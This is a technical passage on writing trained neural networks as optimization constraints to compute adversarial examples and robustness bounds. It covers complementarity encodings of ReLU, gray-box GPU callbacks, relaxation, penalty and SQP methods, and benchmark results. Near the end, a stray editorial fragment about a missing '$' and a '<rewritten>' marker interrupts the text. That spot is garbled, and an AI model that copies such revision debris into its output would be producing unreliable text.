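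Verification researchers then adopted the encoding. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) credits Yang and colleagues as well as Kilwein and colleagues, who worked on power grids. It uses the $p$, $q$ form to look for the nearest adversarial example, whose distance would give the radius of the largest ball around an input that contains none. The paper describes this as replacing an NP-hard integer problem with one that scales polynomially in the number of neurons. Polynomial scaling holds, at most, for the work a solver does to reach a local solution. The encoding is exact, so finding the global minimum is as hard as before, and a distance from a local solve alone is only an upper bound on that radius. Li and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, apply the encoding to the fixed-radius problem, where they want an upper bound.

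Work on relaxations has also adopted the split form. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) represent each neuron by a positive and a negative part whose product is zero, then relax these exact equations to a convex problem over matrices with nonnegative entries. They credit the split to Brown and colleagues, but the 2021 paper by Yang and colleagues uses the same variables.

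## Smooth activations and how much of the network to show the solver

Tanh, the sigmoid and several other common activations have no kink, so a solver such as IPOPT can use them without complementarity constraints. The exact constraint is the function itself, for example $y = \tanh z$ for a neuron with input $z$ and output $y$. It fixes one $y$ for every $z$, so each input again has exactly one completion, and the objective at a feasible point is the network's actual margin. The modeler still has to choose how to write the function and how much of the network to give the solver.

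### Exact forms and their rewritings

| Activation | Exact constraint | Equivalent form |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $y = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ | $y\,(1 + e^{-z}) = 1$ |
| Tanh | $y = \tanh z$ | $y\,(e^{2z} + 1) = e^{2z} - 1$ |
| Swish | $y = z/(1 + e^{-\beta z})$ | $y\,(1 + e^{-\beta z}) = z$ |
| Softplus | $y = \ln(1 + e^{z})$ | $e^{-y} + e^{z-y} = 1$ |
| Softmax | $y_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | $y_i D = e^{z_i}$, with $D = \sum_j e^{z_j}$ |
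| GELU | $y = z\,\Phi(z)$ | none in elementary functions |

In the last row, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. MathOptAI's *API Reference* instead gives an approximation of GELU, $\tfrac12 z\,(1 + \tanh(\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(z + 0.044715\,z^3)))$. Some networks use the same approximation, and the constraint is exact for them. For a network that uses $\Phi$, the solver works on a slightly different function, so only a forward pass through the real network at the returned input gives a valid upper bound.

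The rewritten forms have the same solutions but different numerical properties. For a sigmoid with $z = -20$, the output is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The derivative of the constraint with respect to $y$ is always 1 in the direct form, but in the product form it is $1 + e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is so much larger than ordinary network weights that the linear system becomes badly scaled. Setting $y = 0$ violates the direct form by only $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which a solver would accept, but it violates the product form by 1. The product form's extra precision rarely matters to the next layer, though it would matter if the problem also contained the logarithm of $y$.

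Overflow is another risk. In double precision, $e^{t}$ overflows once $t$ passes about 709. The direct form of the sigmoid then still gives the correct value, zero, but a derivative computed term by term can become infinity divided by infinity. The identity $y = \tfrac12(1 + \tanh(z/2))$ avoids this. A solver that treats $z$ as a variable can reach such values on its way to a solution, even if the trained network never produces them, unless bounds $l \le z \le u$ exclude them. The softplus form in the table avoids overflow at a solution, because $y$ exceeds both 0 and $z$ there, which makes both exponents negative.

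A margin problem doesn't need softmax at all, because softmax keeps the scores in the same order. It matters only if the attack must reach a certain probability. Requiring probability at least 0.6 for a target class $t$ is the same as requiring

$$\sum_{j \ne t} e^{z_j - z_t} \le \tfrac{2}{3},$$

which needs no division and no variable for the denominator. Every exponent is negative at a feasible point.

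Rewriting can also help when a solver lacks an operator. For example, tanh can be written with exponentials. A solver that doesn't support a function directly may approximate it. According to Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, versions of Gurobi before 11 approximated the logistic (sigmoid) function with straight line segments, which could be off by 0.01 by default. Version 11 introduced direct support for nonlinear functions.

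### Full space, reduced space and gray box

The full-space formulation gives the solver every neuron. With an activation $\sigma$, each hidden layer adds the constraints

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}\hat z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad \hat z^{(k)} = \sigma(z^{(k)}),$$

with both $z^{(k)}$ and $\hat z^{(k)}$ as variables. The first equation is linear. The second involves only two variables per neuron, so the modeling language can differentiate it cheaply, and each neuron contributes a single entry to the Hessian. The Jacobian (the matrix of the constraints' first derivatives) has roughly one nonzero entry per network weight.

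The reduced-space formulation substitutes each layer into the next and leaves one nested formula,

$$\mathrm{NN}(x) = W^{(L)}\sigma\bigl(W^{(L-1)}\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)})\cdots) + b^{(L-1)}\bigr) + b^{(L)} .$$

This removes the hidden variables, but the formula can become enormous. If the software stores repeated parts separately each time they appear, each output of a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons contains a million copies of first-layer neurons. The modeling language JuMP also writes out each matrix product as a sum of scalar products (Parker, Dowson and colleagues, 2024, *Formulations and scalability of neural network surrogates in nonlinear optimization problems*).

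In the gray-box formulation, the solver evaluates the network through a callback and never receives its formula. The solver sends an input $x$, and the callback returns $\mathrm{NN}(x)$ and its derivatives. A machine-learning library such as PyTorch computes both, using the same differentiation tools as in training, and it can do so on a graphics processor (GPU). The problem's size then depends only on how many inputs and outputs the network has. A global solver can't use this formulation, because it needs the formula to construct relaxations.

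In the same 2024 work, Parker and colleagues tested all three on a power-grid problem where a tanh network predicts whether the grid's frequency stays high enough after a generator fails. They ran IPOPT on a CPU with exact second derivatives.

| Parameters | Full space | Reduced space (formula) | Gray box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 2 s | 7 s | 8 s |
| 25,000 | 5 s | 1,125 s | 9 s |
| 578,000 | 699 s | out of memory | 11 s |
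| 7 million | crashed | over 10 hours | 22 s |
| 592 million | not run | not run | 748 s |

Evaluating the Hessian took 97% of the time in the 1,125-second run. Full space was fastest for the two small networks but slowed down sharply as the network grew.

The complementarity form of ReLU exists only in full space, and the reason lies in what substitution requires. To eliminate a neuron's output, its constraints must give that output as a smooth function of $z$. For $y - \sigma(z) = 0$ this is immediate. For ReLU, the equations are $p - q = z$ and $pq = 0$, and their derivatives with respect to $p$ and $q$ form the matrix

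$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ q & p \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with determinant } p + q .$$

The determinant is positive when the neuron is clearly on or off, so $p$ depends smoothly on $z$ there. It is zero exactly when the neuron is biactive. Solving for $p$ anyway gives $p = \max(0, z)$, which reintroduces the kink at $z = 0$.

### Second derivatives from one scalar

IPOPT's linear system needs the Hessian of the Lagrangian. If a network with $m$ outputs enters through the constraint $y - \mathrm{NN}(x) = 0$, its contribution, apart from the sign, is

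$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \nabla^2 \mathrm{NN}_i(x),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier of output $i$. The obvious method computes $m$ separate Hessians and then adds them up. For an MNIST classifier, with 784 inputs and ten outputs, that means ten matrices of 784 by 784 entries, most of whose detail disappears in the sum.

Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025), in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, avoid this by changing the order. The multipliers are fixed numbers while the solver evaluates the Hessian, so

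$$\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla^2 \mathrm{NN}_i(x) = \nabla^2\bigl(\lambda^\top \mathrm{NN}(x)\bigr).$$

They add one more linear layer to the network, with $\lambda$ as its weights. The extended network has a single output, and PyTorch differentiates it twice to get one 784-by-784 matrix. A problem that minimizes the margin doesn't need the multipliers, because the margin is already a single number that the software can differentiate directly.

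With the shortcut, the power-grid problem with 592 million parameters took 144 seconds on a CPU and 3 seconds with a GPU. The 2024 runs with exact Hessians took 748 and 15 seconds, but they used different hardware and a different linear solver, so the shortcut may explain only part of the speedup.

IPOPT can also use a quasi-Newton approximation, which estimates the Hessian from changes in the gradient between steps. On the largest network in the 2024 tests, this raised the iteration count from 42 to 56 but cut the CPU time from 748 to 17 seconds. Such approximations can make convergence slower and less reliable, so exact Hessians are the usual choice when they can be computed quickly enough.

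### Adversarial images from large networks

The 2025 experiments included an attack on MNIST classifiers. Given a reference image and a target digit, the solver had to find the image closest to the reference in $\ell_1$ distance for which the network gave the target digit a probability of at least 60%. This is the minimum-distance problem, so each objective value is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest image that meets this condition. The six networks had seven layers and between 167,000 and 274 million parameters. Five used tanh and the largest used the sigmoid. All six ended with softmax and had at least 95% accuracy on the test images.

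Parker and colleagues compare "full-space" with "reduced-space" formulations. Their reduced-space version calls PyTorch instead of writing out the formula, so it is a gray box in this report's terms. IPOPT itself always ran on a CPU. Each cell gives the time, the number of iterations and the distance found.

| Parameters | Full space, CPU | Gray box, CPU | Gray box, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
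| 167,000 | 19 s, 290, 3.3 | 3 s, 28, 3.3 | 2 s, 28, 3.3 |
| 1 million | 348 s, 1,157, 3.3 | 4 s, 43, 3.3 | 4 s, 43, 3.3 |
| 5 million | 11,536 s, 2,110, 6.1 | 10 s, 77, 5.9 | 5 s, 67, 5.9 |
| 18 million | over 5 hours | 63 s, 147, 4.7 | 12 s, 149, 4.8 |
| 70 million | – | 58 s, 80, 2.0 | 8 s, 82, 2.0 |
| 274 million | – | 45 s, 31, 5.3 | 3 s, 28, 5.3 |

At 5 million parameters, the full-space formulation took more than three hours and the gray-box formulation took ten seconds on the same kind of processor. The full-space solve was slower because each iteration took about 5 seconds instead of 0.1 and there were 27 times as many iterations. Parker and colleagues don't have a theory for the extra iterations, though they point to similar observations in other applications. Extra intermediate variables can also help Newton's method, as in the work on "lifting" that Dowson and colleagues mention.

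The two formulations also reached different distances at 5 million parameters, 6.1 for the full space and 5.9 for the gray box. Both describe the same network, so they share a true minimum, which can't be above 5.9. The full-space solve either ended at a worse point or stopped with a slightly less accurate solution. At 18 million parameters, even the same formulation gave 4.7 on the CPU and 4.8 with the GPU, since small rounding differences can send a local solver along another path. Two such cases are too few to conclude that the gray box generally finds better local minima. On the power-grid problem, every completed run reached the same objective value.

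The structure of the problems explains the time per iteration. For the network with 5 million parameters, the full-space problem had about 12,000 variables, 11,000 constraints and 5 million nonzero entries in its Jacobian, but only 5,000 in its Hessian. The gray-box problem had about 2,000 variables, 805 constraints and 10,000 Jacobian entries, whatever the size of the network. Its Hessian had 307,000, which is about the number of distinct entries in a symmetric 784-by-784 matrix. In full space, the solver's own work took more than 99% of the time. In the gray box, evaluating the Hessian took most of the time, 81% for the largest network on the CPU, and a GPU can speed this up.

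In full space, most of the solver's work is factorizing the KKT matrix, the matrix of the linear system it solves at each step. *Exploiting block triangular submatrices in KKT systems* (Parker, Garcia and Bent, 2026) shows that this work comes from the new nonzero entries that standard factorization creates where the matrix had zeros. For the MNIST network with 18 million parameters, the matrix had 18 million nonzero entries and its factors had 65 million.

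Their remedy uses the order of the layers. The network's own equations form a triangular system with identity blocks on the diagonal, so the method can solve them layer by layer, much like a forward pass, without factorizing them. It factorizes only a small matrix of about 3,000 rows, which links the inputs and outputs to the rest of the problem. On ten linear systems from the largest MNIST problem, the method was 2.9 times as fast as the standard solver MA57, and on a power-grid problem it was 15 times as fast as another standard solver. On the MNIST network with 1 million parameters, it was four times slower. The 18-million-parameter systems still took over 4 seconds each on a single processor core, so this method alone would not match the gray box's speed. It also requires that the network's equations be solvable for the hidden variables, which fails at a biactive neuron in the complementarity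 encoding.

### ReLU through a callback

A gray box also accepts a ReLU network, because PyTorch returns a derivative everywhere, even at a kink. Yang and colleagues tried this on an engine problem, with a callback that supplied values and gradients. IPOPT converged with swish but not with ReLU. The problem covered a 25-minute drive second by second, with 1,500 network calls and 7,501 variables, including the engine's compression ratio, which was shared by every second.

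The running example shows how the dual infeasibility, the error in the first KKT equation, can stay high and keep the solver from stopping. Maximizing the margin instead of minimizing it gives the solution $x = 0$, where the margin is 0.5. A solver that minimizes $-f$ finds a slope of 0.4 everywhere to the right of zero and −0.8 everywhere to the left. No bound is active nearby, so no multiplier can cancel the slope. At $x = 0.000001$, the solver is almost at the solution, but the dual infeasibility is still 0.4, and just left of zero it is 0.8. The generalized gradient would show that $x = 0$ is stationary, but a callback returns only one slope at a time. With a smooth activation, the slope would pass continuously through zero, and the error would shrink as the solver approached the solution.

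The same thing can happen when an attack minimizes the margin. Over an $\ell_\infty$ ball, a piecewise-linear function has a minimum at a corner of one of its linear regions, and the sides of that corner can be pixel bounds or neuron kinks. Multipliers balance the slope at the bounds, but a gray-box solver has no multipliers for the kinks. Estimated Hessians probably make this worse, because the gradient's jump at a kink doesn't shrink with the step, so a very short step can give an enormous curvature estimate.

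Still, this approach can produce useful attacks. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) looked for inputs at which a network's predictions for a small power grid differ strongly from the solution of the physical equations. The network had about 7.5 million parameters and many ReLU layers, and Parker gave it to IPOPT as a gray box. IPOPT "converged" on 87 of 118 problems (74%), which Parker calls surprising given the kinks. One attack changed the voltage at a single point of the grid by 4% of the nominal voltage.

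Parker counts a run as converged if it ends at a feasible point within 500 iterations. This is weaker than requiring the full KKT conditions, but it is enough for an upper bound, so the kinks don't invalidate the bounds from a gray-box ReLU solve. They do make it hard to tell when the solver should stop and whether the final point is a local minimum.

### What current software offers

Dowson and colleagues compare five packages that insert trained networks into optimization models. The entries for MathOptAI.jl also reflect version 1.0, which Dowson, Kof and Parker (2026) announced in August in *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released*.

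| Package | Works with | Full space | Reduced space | Gray box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathOptAI.jl | JuMP, ExaModels | default | option | option, with GPU |
| OMLT | Pyomo, JuMP | yes | yes | no |
| GAMSPy | GAMS | yes | no | no |
| gurobi-machinelearning | Gurobi | yes | no | no |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | SCIP | yes | no | no |

OMLT and GAMSPy both support convolution and pooling layers, and OMLT also supports several kinds of graph network. The comparison leaves out the alternative encodings each package offers for the same activation. Before using a local solver on a ReLU network, one should therefore check whether the package encodes ReLU with a maximum, a product or a binary variable.

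MathOptAI.jl writes ReLU as a maximum by default, so a user who adds a ReLU network and calls IPOPT gets the larger full-space problem without the smooth constraints. The `ReLUQuadratic` setting gives the complementarity form. Its optional relaxation parameter changes $pq = 0$ to $pq \le \varepsilon$, which is no longer exact. `ReLUEpigraph` drops the product and is meant for networks that are convex functions of their input, so it generally doesn't suit a margin problem.

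MathOptAI's documentation from before version 1.0 says that the gray-box option left out the Hessian by default, so IPOPT had to approximate it. According to Dowson and colleagues, version 1.0 sets up the Hessian automatically. Its support for ExaModels may also remove a limitation of the 2025 experiments, in which only the network ran on the GPU. ExaModels' *Oracle Constraints* describes callbacks that work directly on GPU data with MadNLP, an interior-point solver that can run on a GPU.

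### Choosing a formulation

The activation comes first, then the size of the network. The limits below come from only two kinds of problem, so they are rough.

| Network | Formulation |
|---|---|
| Smooth, up to some tens of thousands of parameters | full space |
| Smooth, larger | gray box, with a GPU from a few million parameters |
| ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation, up to about a million parameters | full space with complementarity constraints for the unstable neurons |
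| ReLU, larger | gray box, treating the result only as an attack |
| Any network that a global solver must also handle | full space |

The limit of a million parameters for ReLU networks is an extrapolation from tanh networks, where full space took six minutes at that size and more than three hours at 5 million parameters. The limit may be higher for a ReLU network with few unstable neurons. Reduced space with a written-out formula was slower than full space even at 7,000 parameters, so there is little reason to use it for an attack.

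The number of inputs also limits the gray box, because the size of its Hessian grows with the square of that number. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, but a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, and storing half of the symmetric Hessian would take about 90 gigabytes. For such images, the gray box needs an approximate Hessian even if the network is small.

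## How a solver copes with complementarity constraints

The complementarity encoding gives a solver such as IPOPT smooth functions, but the constraints $p \ge 0$, $q \ge 0$ and $pq \le 0$ violate the usual constraint qualification, which the solver assumes, at every feasible point. A local minimum is guaranteed to satisfy the KKT conditions only if some constraint qualification holds. *Numerical methods for mathematical programs with complementarity constraints* (Nurkanović, 2025) divides the remedies into regularization and penalty methods, which soften the product constraint, and active-set methods, which decide which variable in each pair is zero.

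### No interior and no unique multipliers

The usual constraint qualification, the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition, requires, among other things, a direction that strictly improves every inequality currently holding with equality. For one neuron, moving along a direction $(d_p, d_q)$ changes the product $pq$ at the rate $q\,d_p + p\,d_q$.

- If the neuron is on, then $p > 0$ and $q = 0$. The constraint $q \ge 0$ requires $d_q > 0$, while $pq \le 0$ requires $p\,d_q < 0$, and no direction does both. If the neuron is off, the same holds with $p$ and $q$ exchanged.
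- If the neuron is biactive, both variables are zero and the rate is zero in every direction, so it can't be negative.

Writing the product as $pq = 0$, or summing the products of all neurons, does not help. In *CCOpt*, a paper on a new MPCC solver, Pozharskiy, Pacaud and colleagues (2026) point out that the failure leaves the set of Lagrange multipliers unbounded and makes standard solvers inefficient.

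The running example shows this at its local minimum $x = 1$, where the first neuron has $p_1 = 1$ and $q_1 = 0$. Let $\xi_1$ be the multiplier of $p_1q_1 \le 0$ and $\nu_1$ the multiplier of $q_1 \ge 0$. The KKT conditions reduce to

$$\nu_1 = \xi_1 - 0.4, \qquad \nu_1 \ge 0 .$$

The pair $\xi_1 = 0.4$, $\nu_1 = 0$ satisfies them, but so does $\xi_1 = 1{,}000{,}000$, $\nu_1 = 999{,}999.6$. The two constraints have parallel gradients, so the solver can increase one multiplier and cancel the effect by increasing the other. The same is true of the second neuron, with $\xi_2 \ge 0.8$.

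The logarithms in an interior-point method also require a point that satisfies all inequalities strictly, but no numbers satisfy $p > 0$, $q > 0$ and $pq < 0$. *Interior-Point Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear Programming* (2002) lists unbounded multipliers, linearly dependent gradients and the choice of a starting point as the main difficulties.

These difficulties make a solver less reliable but don't always stop it. By default, IPOPT widens every bound by about $10^{-8}$ before it starts, so even $pq \le 0$ has a thin interior. Yang and colleagues ran IPOPT with default options on engine design problems. The largest had five hidden layers of 16 neurons and 1,500 time steps, which gives 120,000 complementarity pairs. With the complementarity encoding, IPOPT always found a local solution within three hours, though some solutions were up to 10% worse than the best known. Starting from a good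 feasible point roughly halved the time.

### Relaxing the product

The oldest regularization, which Stefan Scholtes proposed in 2001, replaces $pq \le 0$ by

$$pq \le \varepsilon$$

with a small positive $\varepsilon$. Points with $p, q > 0$ and $pq < \varepsilon$ now satisfy all three inequalities strictly. The solver solves the relaxed problem, reduces $\varepsilon$, and continues from the solution it has just found.

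Relaxing the constraint smooths the ReLU. Where the relaxed constraint holds with equality, $q = p - z$ turns $pq = \varepsilon$ into the quadratic equation $p^2 - zp - \varepsilon = 0$. Its positive root is

$$p = \frac{z + \sqrt{z^2 + 4\varepsilon}}{2} .$$

This function has no kink and approaches $\max(0, z)$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The inequality lets $p$ lie anywhere between the true ReLU value and this curve. Minimizing the margin pushes $p$ up to the curve where a larger output would lower the margin, and down to the true value where it would raise the margin. An equality $pq = \varepsilon$ would put every neuron on the curve, including those that the inequality leaves exact.

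The relaxation also removes the ambiguity in the multipliers. At $x = 1$ in the running example, the relaxed problem has only one valid pair for the two product constraints,

$$\xi_1 = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{1 + 4\varepsilon}}, \qquad \xi_2 = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{1 + 4\varepsilon}},$$

and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks these tend to 0.4 and 0.8, the smallest of the infinitely many values that the exact problem allows.

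Under a constraint qualification adapted to MPCCs, stationary points of the relaxed problems converge to a point that is stationary for the original problem in a weakened sense, but this point need not be a local minimum. According to Pozharskiy and colleagues, Scholtes's method, unlike many later relaxations, keeps a guarantee of this kind even if the solver solves each relaxed problem only approximately. *Mathematical Programs with Complementarity Constraints* (Kirches, 2023) covers several of these later relaxations, such as those of Lin and Fukushima and of Kanzow and Schwartz.

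### How a large ε changes the landscape

In the running example, minimization pushes both neurons' outputs up to the smoothed curve. The relaxed margin is then

$$f_\varepsilon(x) = 0.5 + 0.2x - 0.6\sqrt{x^2 + 4\varepsilon} .$$

Its derivative is zero where $\sqrt{x^2 + 4\varepsilon} = 3x$, which gives a maximum at $x = \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. A descent that starts to the left of this point ends at the adversarial example, $x = -1$, where the true margin is −0.3, and one that starts to the right ends at $x = 1$, where the true margin is 0.1.

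| $\varepsilon$ | Position of the peak | Share of the range from which descent reaches $x=-1$ | $f_\varepsilon(-1)$ | $f_\varepsilon(1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | all | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | −0.739 | −0.339 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 55% | −0.324 | 0.076 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.002 | 50.1% | −0.300012 | 0.099988 |

When $\varepsilon$ is at least 2, the peak is at or beyond the right end of the range, so every start inside the range leads to the better minimum, $x = -1$. This point remains a local minimum as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the solver stays there. If the solver instead runs only once, at $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the result depends on the starting point in almost the same way as it does for projected gradient descent.

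This is only an illustration, and smoothing can also lead to the worse minimum. Suppose the allowed range were $-0.4 \le x \le 1$, for instance because a pixel can't go below zero. The true margin is then 0.18 at the left end and 0.1 at the right end, so the right end is the global minimum. But for $\varepsilon \ge 2$ the relaxed margin rises from left to right, so the solver moves to the left end from any start inside the range, and shrinking $\varepsilon$ afterwards doesn't move it to the right end.

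Some evidence from larger problems suggests that the early stages matter. Pozharskiy and colleagues tried three rules for reducing $\varepsilon$ on qpec-200-2, a test problem with many local minima, and each rule ended at a different minimum. The rule that keeps $\varepsilon$ close to 1 for longer and solves the early relaxed problems more accurately reached the lowest objective, −24.11. The other two reached −24.07 and −24.06. Pozharskiy and colleagues suspect that less accurate early solves make less use of the smoothing. The differences are small and come from one problem, so they don't show how much an attack on a neural network would gain.

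Researchers working on neural networks have mostly skipped the gradual reduction of $\varepsilon$. Chehade and colleagues suggest a fixed $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, and Li and colleagues recommend a value between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$. Such small values help with the feasible set's lack of an interior but hardly change the optimization landscape.

### What the tolerance does to the margin

A small $\varepsilon$ still allows false activations. For a neuron with input $z$, the largest error in its output is

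$$\frac{\sqrt{z^2 + 4\varepsilon} - |z|}{2} \;\le\; \min\!\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon},\ \frac{\varepsilon}{|z|}\right).$$

The error reaches $\sqrt\varepsilon$ at $z = 0$ and falls quickly as the input moves away from zero. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, it is about 0.0032 for a biactive neuron, 0.0009 for an input of 0.01 and 0.00001 for an input of 1.

Later layers then multiply it. Let $e^{(k)}$ be a vector of bounds on the output errors in hidden layer $k$, let $|W^{(k)}|$ be the weight matrix with all entries replaced by their absolute values, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a vector of ones. Since the ReLU never enlarges a difference between two inputs,

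$$e^{(1)} = \sqrt\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1, \qquad e^{(k)} = |W^{(k)}|\,e^{(k-1)} + \sqrt\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1 .$$

For example, suppose a network has two hidden layers of 50 neurons, all weights between these layers have absolute value 0.1, and each neuron in the second layer affects the margin with weight 0.2. The error is then at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the first layer, $6\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the second and $60\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the margin. The bound on the margin error is 0.19 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 0.006 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. This worst case is unrealistic, because every neuron would have to be biactive and all the errors would have to change the margin in the same direction.

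At $x = 0$ in the running example, both neurons are biactive and the relaxed margin is too low by

$$0.4\sqrt\varepsilon + 0.8\sqrt\varepsilon = 1.2\sqrt\varepsilon ,$$

or about 0.0038 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 0.00012 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$.

Li and colleagues call the effect on their upper bound negligible and put it below $10^{-5}$ for the whole range of $\varepsilon$ they recommend. Whether this holds depends on how far the neurons are from zero. Let $w_j$ be the absolute amount by which the margin changes per unit of neuron $j$'s output. To first order, the error stays below $10^{-5}$ if

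$$\varepsilon \sum_j \frac{w_j}{|z_j|} < 10^{-5} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the sum may be as large as 1,000, which is easy to satisfy if no neuron is close to zero. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, it must be below 1, and even the running example's solution at $x = -1$ narrowly fails, with a sum of 1.2 and an error of 0.000012.

The other limit, $\sqrt\varepsilon$, applies to biactive neurons. In 100 CIFAR-10 cases, Li and colleagues usually found fewer than five neurons with both variables near zero, and never more than ten. If five such neurons each had a weight of 0.1, the error could reach 0.0016 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 0.00005 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. The figure of $10^{-5}$ is therefore plausible for many solutions at the small end of the range, but it isn't a general limit.

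The relaxed objective is also not a valid upper bound on $f^*$, because the global minimum of a relaxed problem can be lower than $f^*$ but never higher. In the table above, the relaxed margin at $x = 1$ is −0.339 for $\varepsilon = 0.5$, although the network classifies that input correctly with a margin of 0.1. A forward pass at the returned $x$ gives a margin that is a valid upper bound.

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero doesn't remove the need for a forward pass, because the solver stops once the products are within its tolerance. Pozharskiy and colleagues consider it impractical to reduce the products below about $10^{-8}$ in double precision. At a biactive pair, a product of $10^{-8}$ still allows both variables to be $10^{-4}$.

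### Moving the product into the objective

A penalty method drops the product constraints and minimizes

$$f + \rho \sum_j p_j q_j$$

subject to the linear equations and the bounds. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, all remaining constraints are linear, so the trouble with the constraint qualification disappears. The objective becomes nonconvex instead.

A finite penalty can be enough to make the products exactly zero. At $x = 1$ in the running example, the second neuron is off, with $p_2 = 0$ and $q_2 = 1$. Raising both variables by $t$ keeps their difference correct and changes the penalized objective by

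$$-0.8\,t + \rho\,t(1 + t) .$$

For small $t$, this is an improvement if $\rho < 0.8$ and a loss if $\rho > 0.8$. The threshold of 0.8 is the smallest multiplier $\xi_2$ from the exact problem. With $\rho = 0.5$, the best value is $t = 0.3$, so the solver would assign an output of 0.3 to a neuron whose true output is zero.

The threshold grows when a neuron is close to zero. If $q_2$ were 0.01 instead of 1, $\rho$ would have to be at least 80 by the same calculation. Penalties that large make the problem badly scaled, so most methods start with a moderate $\rho$ and raise it only when the products stop shrinking.

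Liu and Dvorkin (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, build an algorithm for ReLU networks on this penalty. They rewrite each product as a difference of two convex functions:

$$\rho\,pq = \frac{\rho}{4}(p+q)^2 - \frac{\rho}{4}(p-q)^2 .$$

Only the last term makes the objective nonconvex. At each iteration, the algorithm replaces that term with its tangent at the current point and solves the resulting convex problem. The term is concave, so its tangent is never below it. The convex objective is therefore never below the penalized objective and equals it at the current point, so the penalized objective can't rise from one iteration to the next.

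For the running example, one can solve the convex problem by hand. Since $p - q$ is the neuron's input, the last term depends only on $x$. If the current point $x_k$ is at least $0.4/\rho$, the products remain zero and the solution is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{0.4}{\rho},$$

until the upper limit of 1 stops it. This is gradient descent with step size $1/\rho$. From $x = 0.2$, the algorithm reaches $x = 1$ in four iterations with $\rho = 2$ and in 40 with $\rho = 20$. Both runs end at the worse minimum, because the algorithm is still a local method. From a negative start, the steps are $0.8/\rho$ and lead to $x = -1$.

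A useful penalty is therefore only slightly above the threshold. To estimate the threshold, Liu and Dvorkin choose a random input at which no neuron is exactly zero, fix the activation pattern there and solve the resulting linear program. The multipliers at its solution, divided by the neurons' $p$ or $q$ values, give a lower limit $\bar\rho$, which is 0.8 in the running example. They recommend penalties between $1.2\bar\rho$ and $2\bar\rho$. Even then, the algorithm is not guaranteed to end with all products at zero. If it does, the point is strongly stationary, which is the strictest of several notions of stationarity for MPCCs.

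In their experiments, data centers shift electricity demand between locations to lower their bill, which a neural network predicts. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the estimate was $\bar\rho = 110.5$, and the algorithm with a penalty of $1.5\bar\rho$ matched the global minimum that Gurobi found. Larger penalties took about ten times as many iterations, and one 20 times as large led to a worse solution. With penalties below the chosen value, the algorithm either did not converge or returned points that violated complementarity.

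On a network with five hidden layers and 1,000 neurons, 47 of 50 runs succeeded. They took about an hour on average, with 0.37 seconds per iteration and usually fewer than 100,000 iterations. Mixed-integer programming was infeasible at this size, so the distance from the global minimum is unknown. An hour is a long time to spend on one margin of one image, though each iteration needs only a convex solver.

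### Following one branch at a time

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) minimizes a quadratic model of the problem at each step, subject to linearized constraints. At a feasible point where a neuron is on, the linearized product and the bound $q \ge 0$ together give $q = 0$, which is the correct equation for the current linear region. One of the two constraints is redundant, and the solver can discard it. The unbounded multipliers then cause little trouble, because SQP needs only one valid set of multipliers.

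Away from feasible points, the linearization is less accurate. At positive values $(p_0, q_0)$, the linearized constraint $pq \le 0$ becomes

$$\frac{p}{p_0} + \frac{q}{q_0} \le 1 .$$

Together with the bounds, the linearized constraint confines the next point to a triangle with corners at $(0,0)$, $(p_0,0)$ and $(0,q_0)$. With $p_0 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0.001$, the neuron's output can't exceed 1 in the next step, so the quadratic problem has no solution if the other constraints require an output of 1.2. If $q_0$ were exactly 0, the linearized constraint would put no upper limit on the output.

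` block above is missing a closing `$` after $q$. This is the corrected version:

<rewritten>
A biactive neuron causes the opposite problem. Its linearized product constraint is $0 \le 0$, which excludes nothing, so a solver step can increase $p$ and $q$ together. In the running example, the neuron is biactive at the original input $x = 0$, which makes this natural starting point for an attack a poor one for this method. A small random shift of the input would avoid the problem.

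When linearized constraints are inconsistent, the elastic mode of some SQP solvers allows violations but penalizes them. *On Using the Elastic Mode in Nonlinear Programming Approaches* (2004) shows that a bounded penalty weight is enough for an MPCC if the solution has at least one valid set of multipliers and the objective grows at least quadratically around the solution.

Fletcher and Leyffer (2004), in *Solving mathematical programs with complementarity constraints as nonlinear programs*, tested standard solvers on MacMPEC, a large collection of MPCCs. They found SQP very well suited to these problems and better than the interior-point solvers of the time. The commercial solver CONOPT also works with active sets. It solves the equality constraints for some variables and searches over the rest, so it tends to move along the feasible set instead of approaching it from inside.

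Other active-set methods choose explicitly which variable in each pair is zero. For a ReLU network, this choice is an activation pattern, and fixing it leaves only a linear program to solve over an $\ell_\infty$ ball. The methods then solve a linear program with complementarity constraints (LPCC) only for the biactive pairs, to check whether switching some of those neurons would allow a further decrease. They move to a better branch if they find one and stop otherwise.

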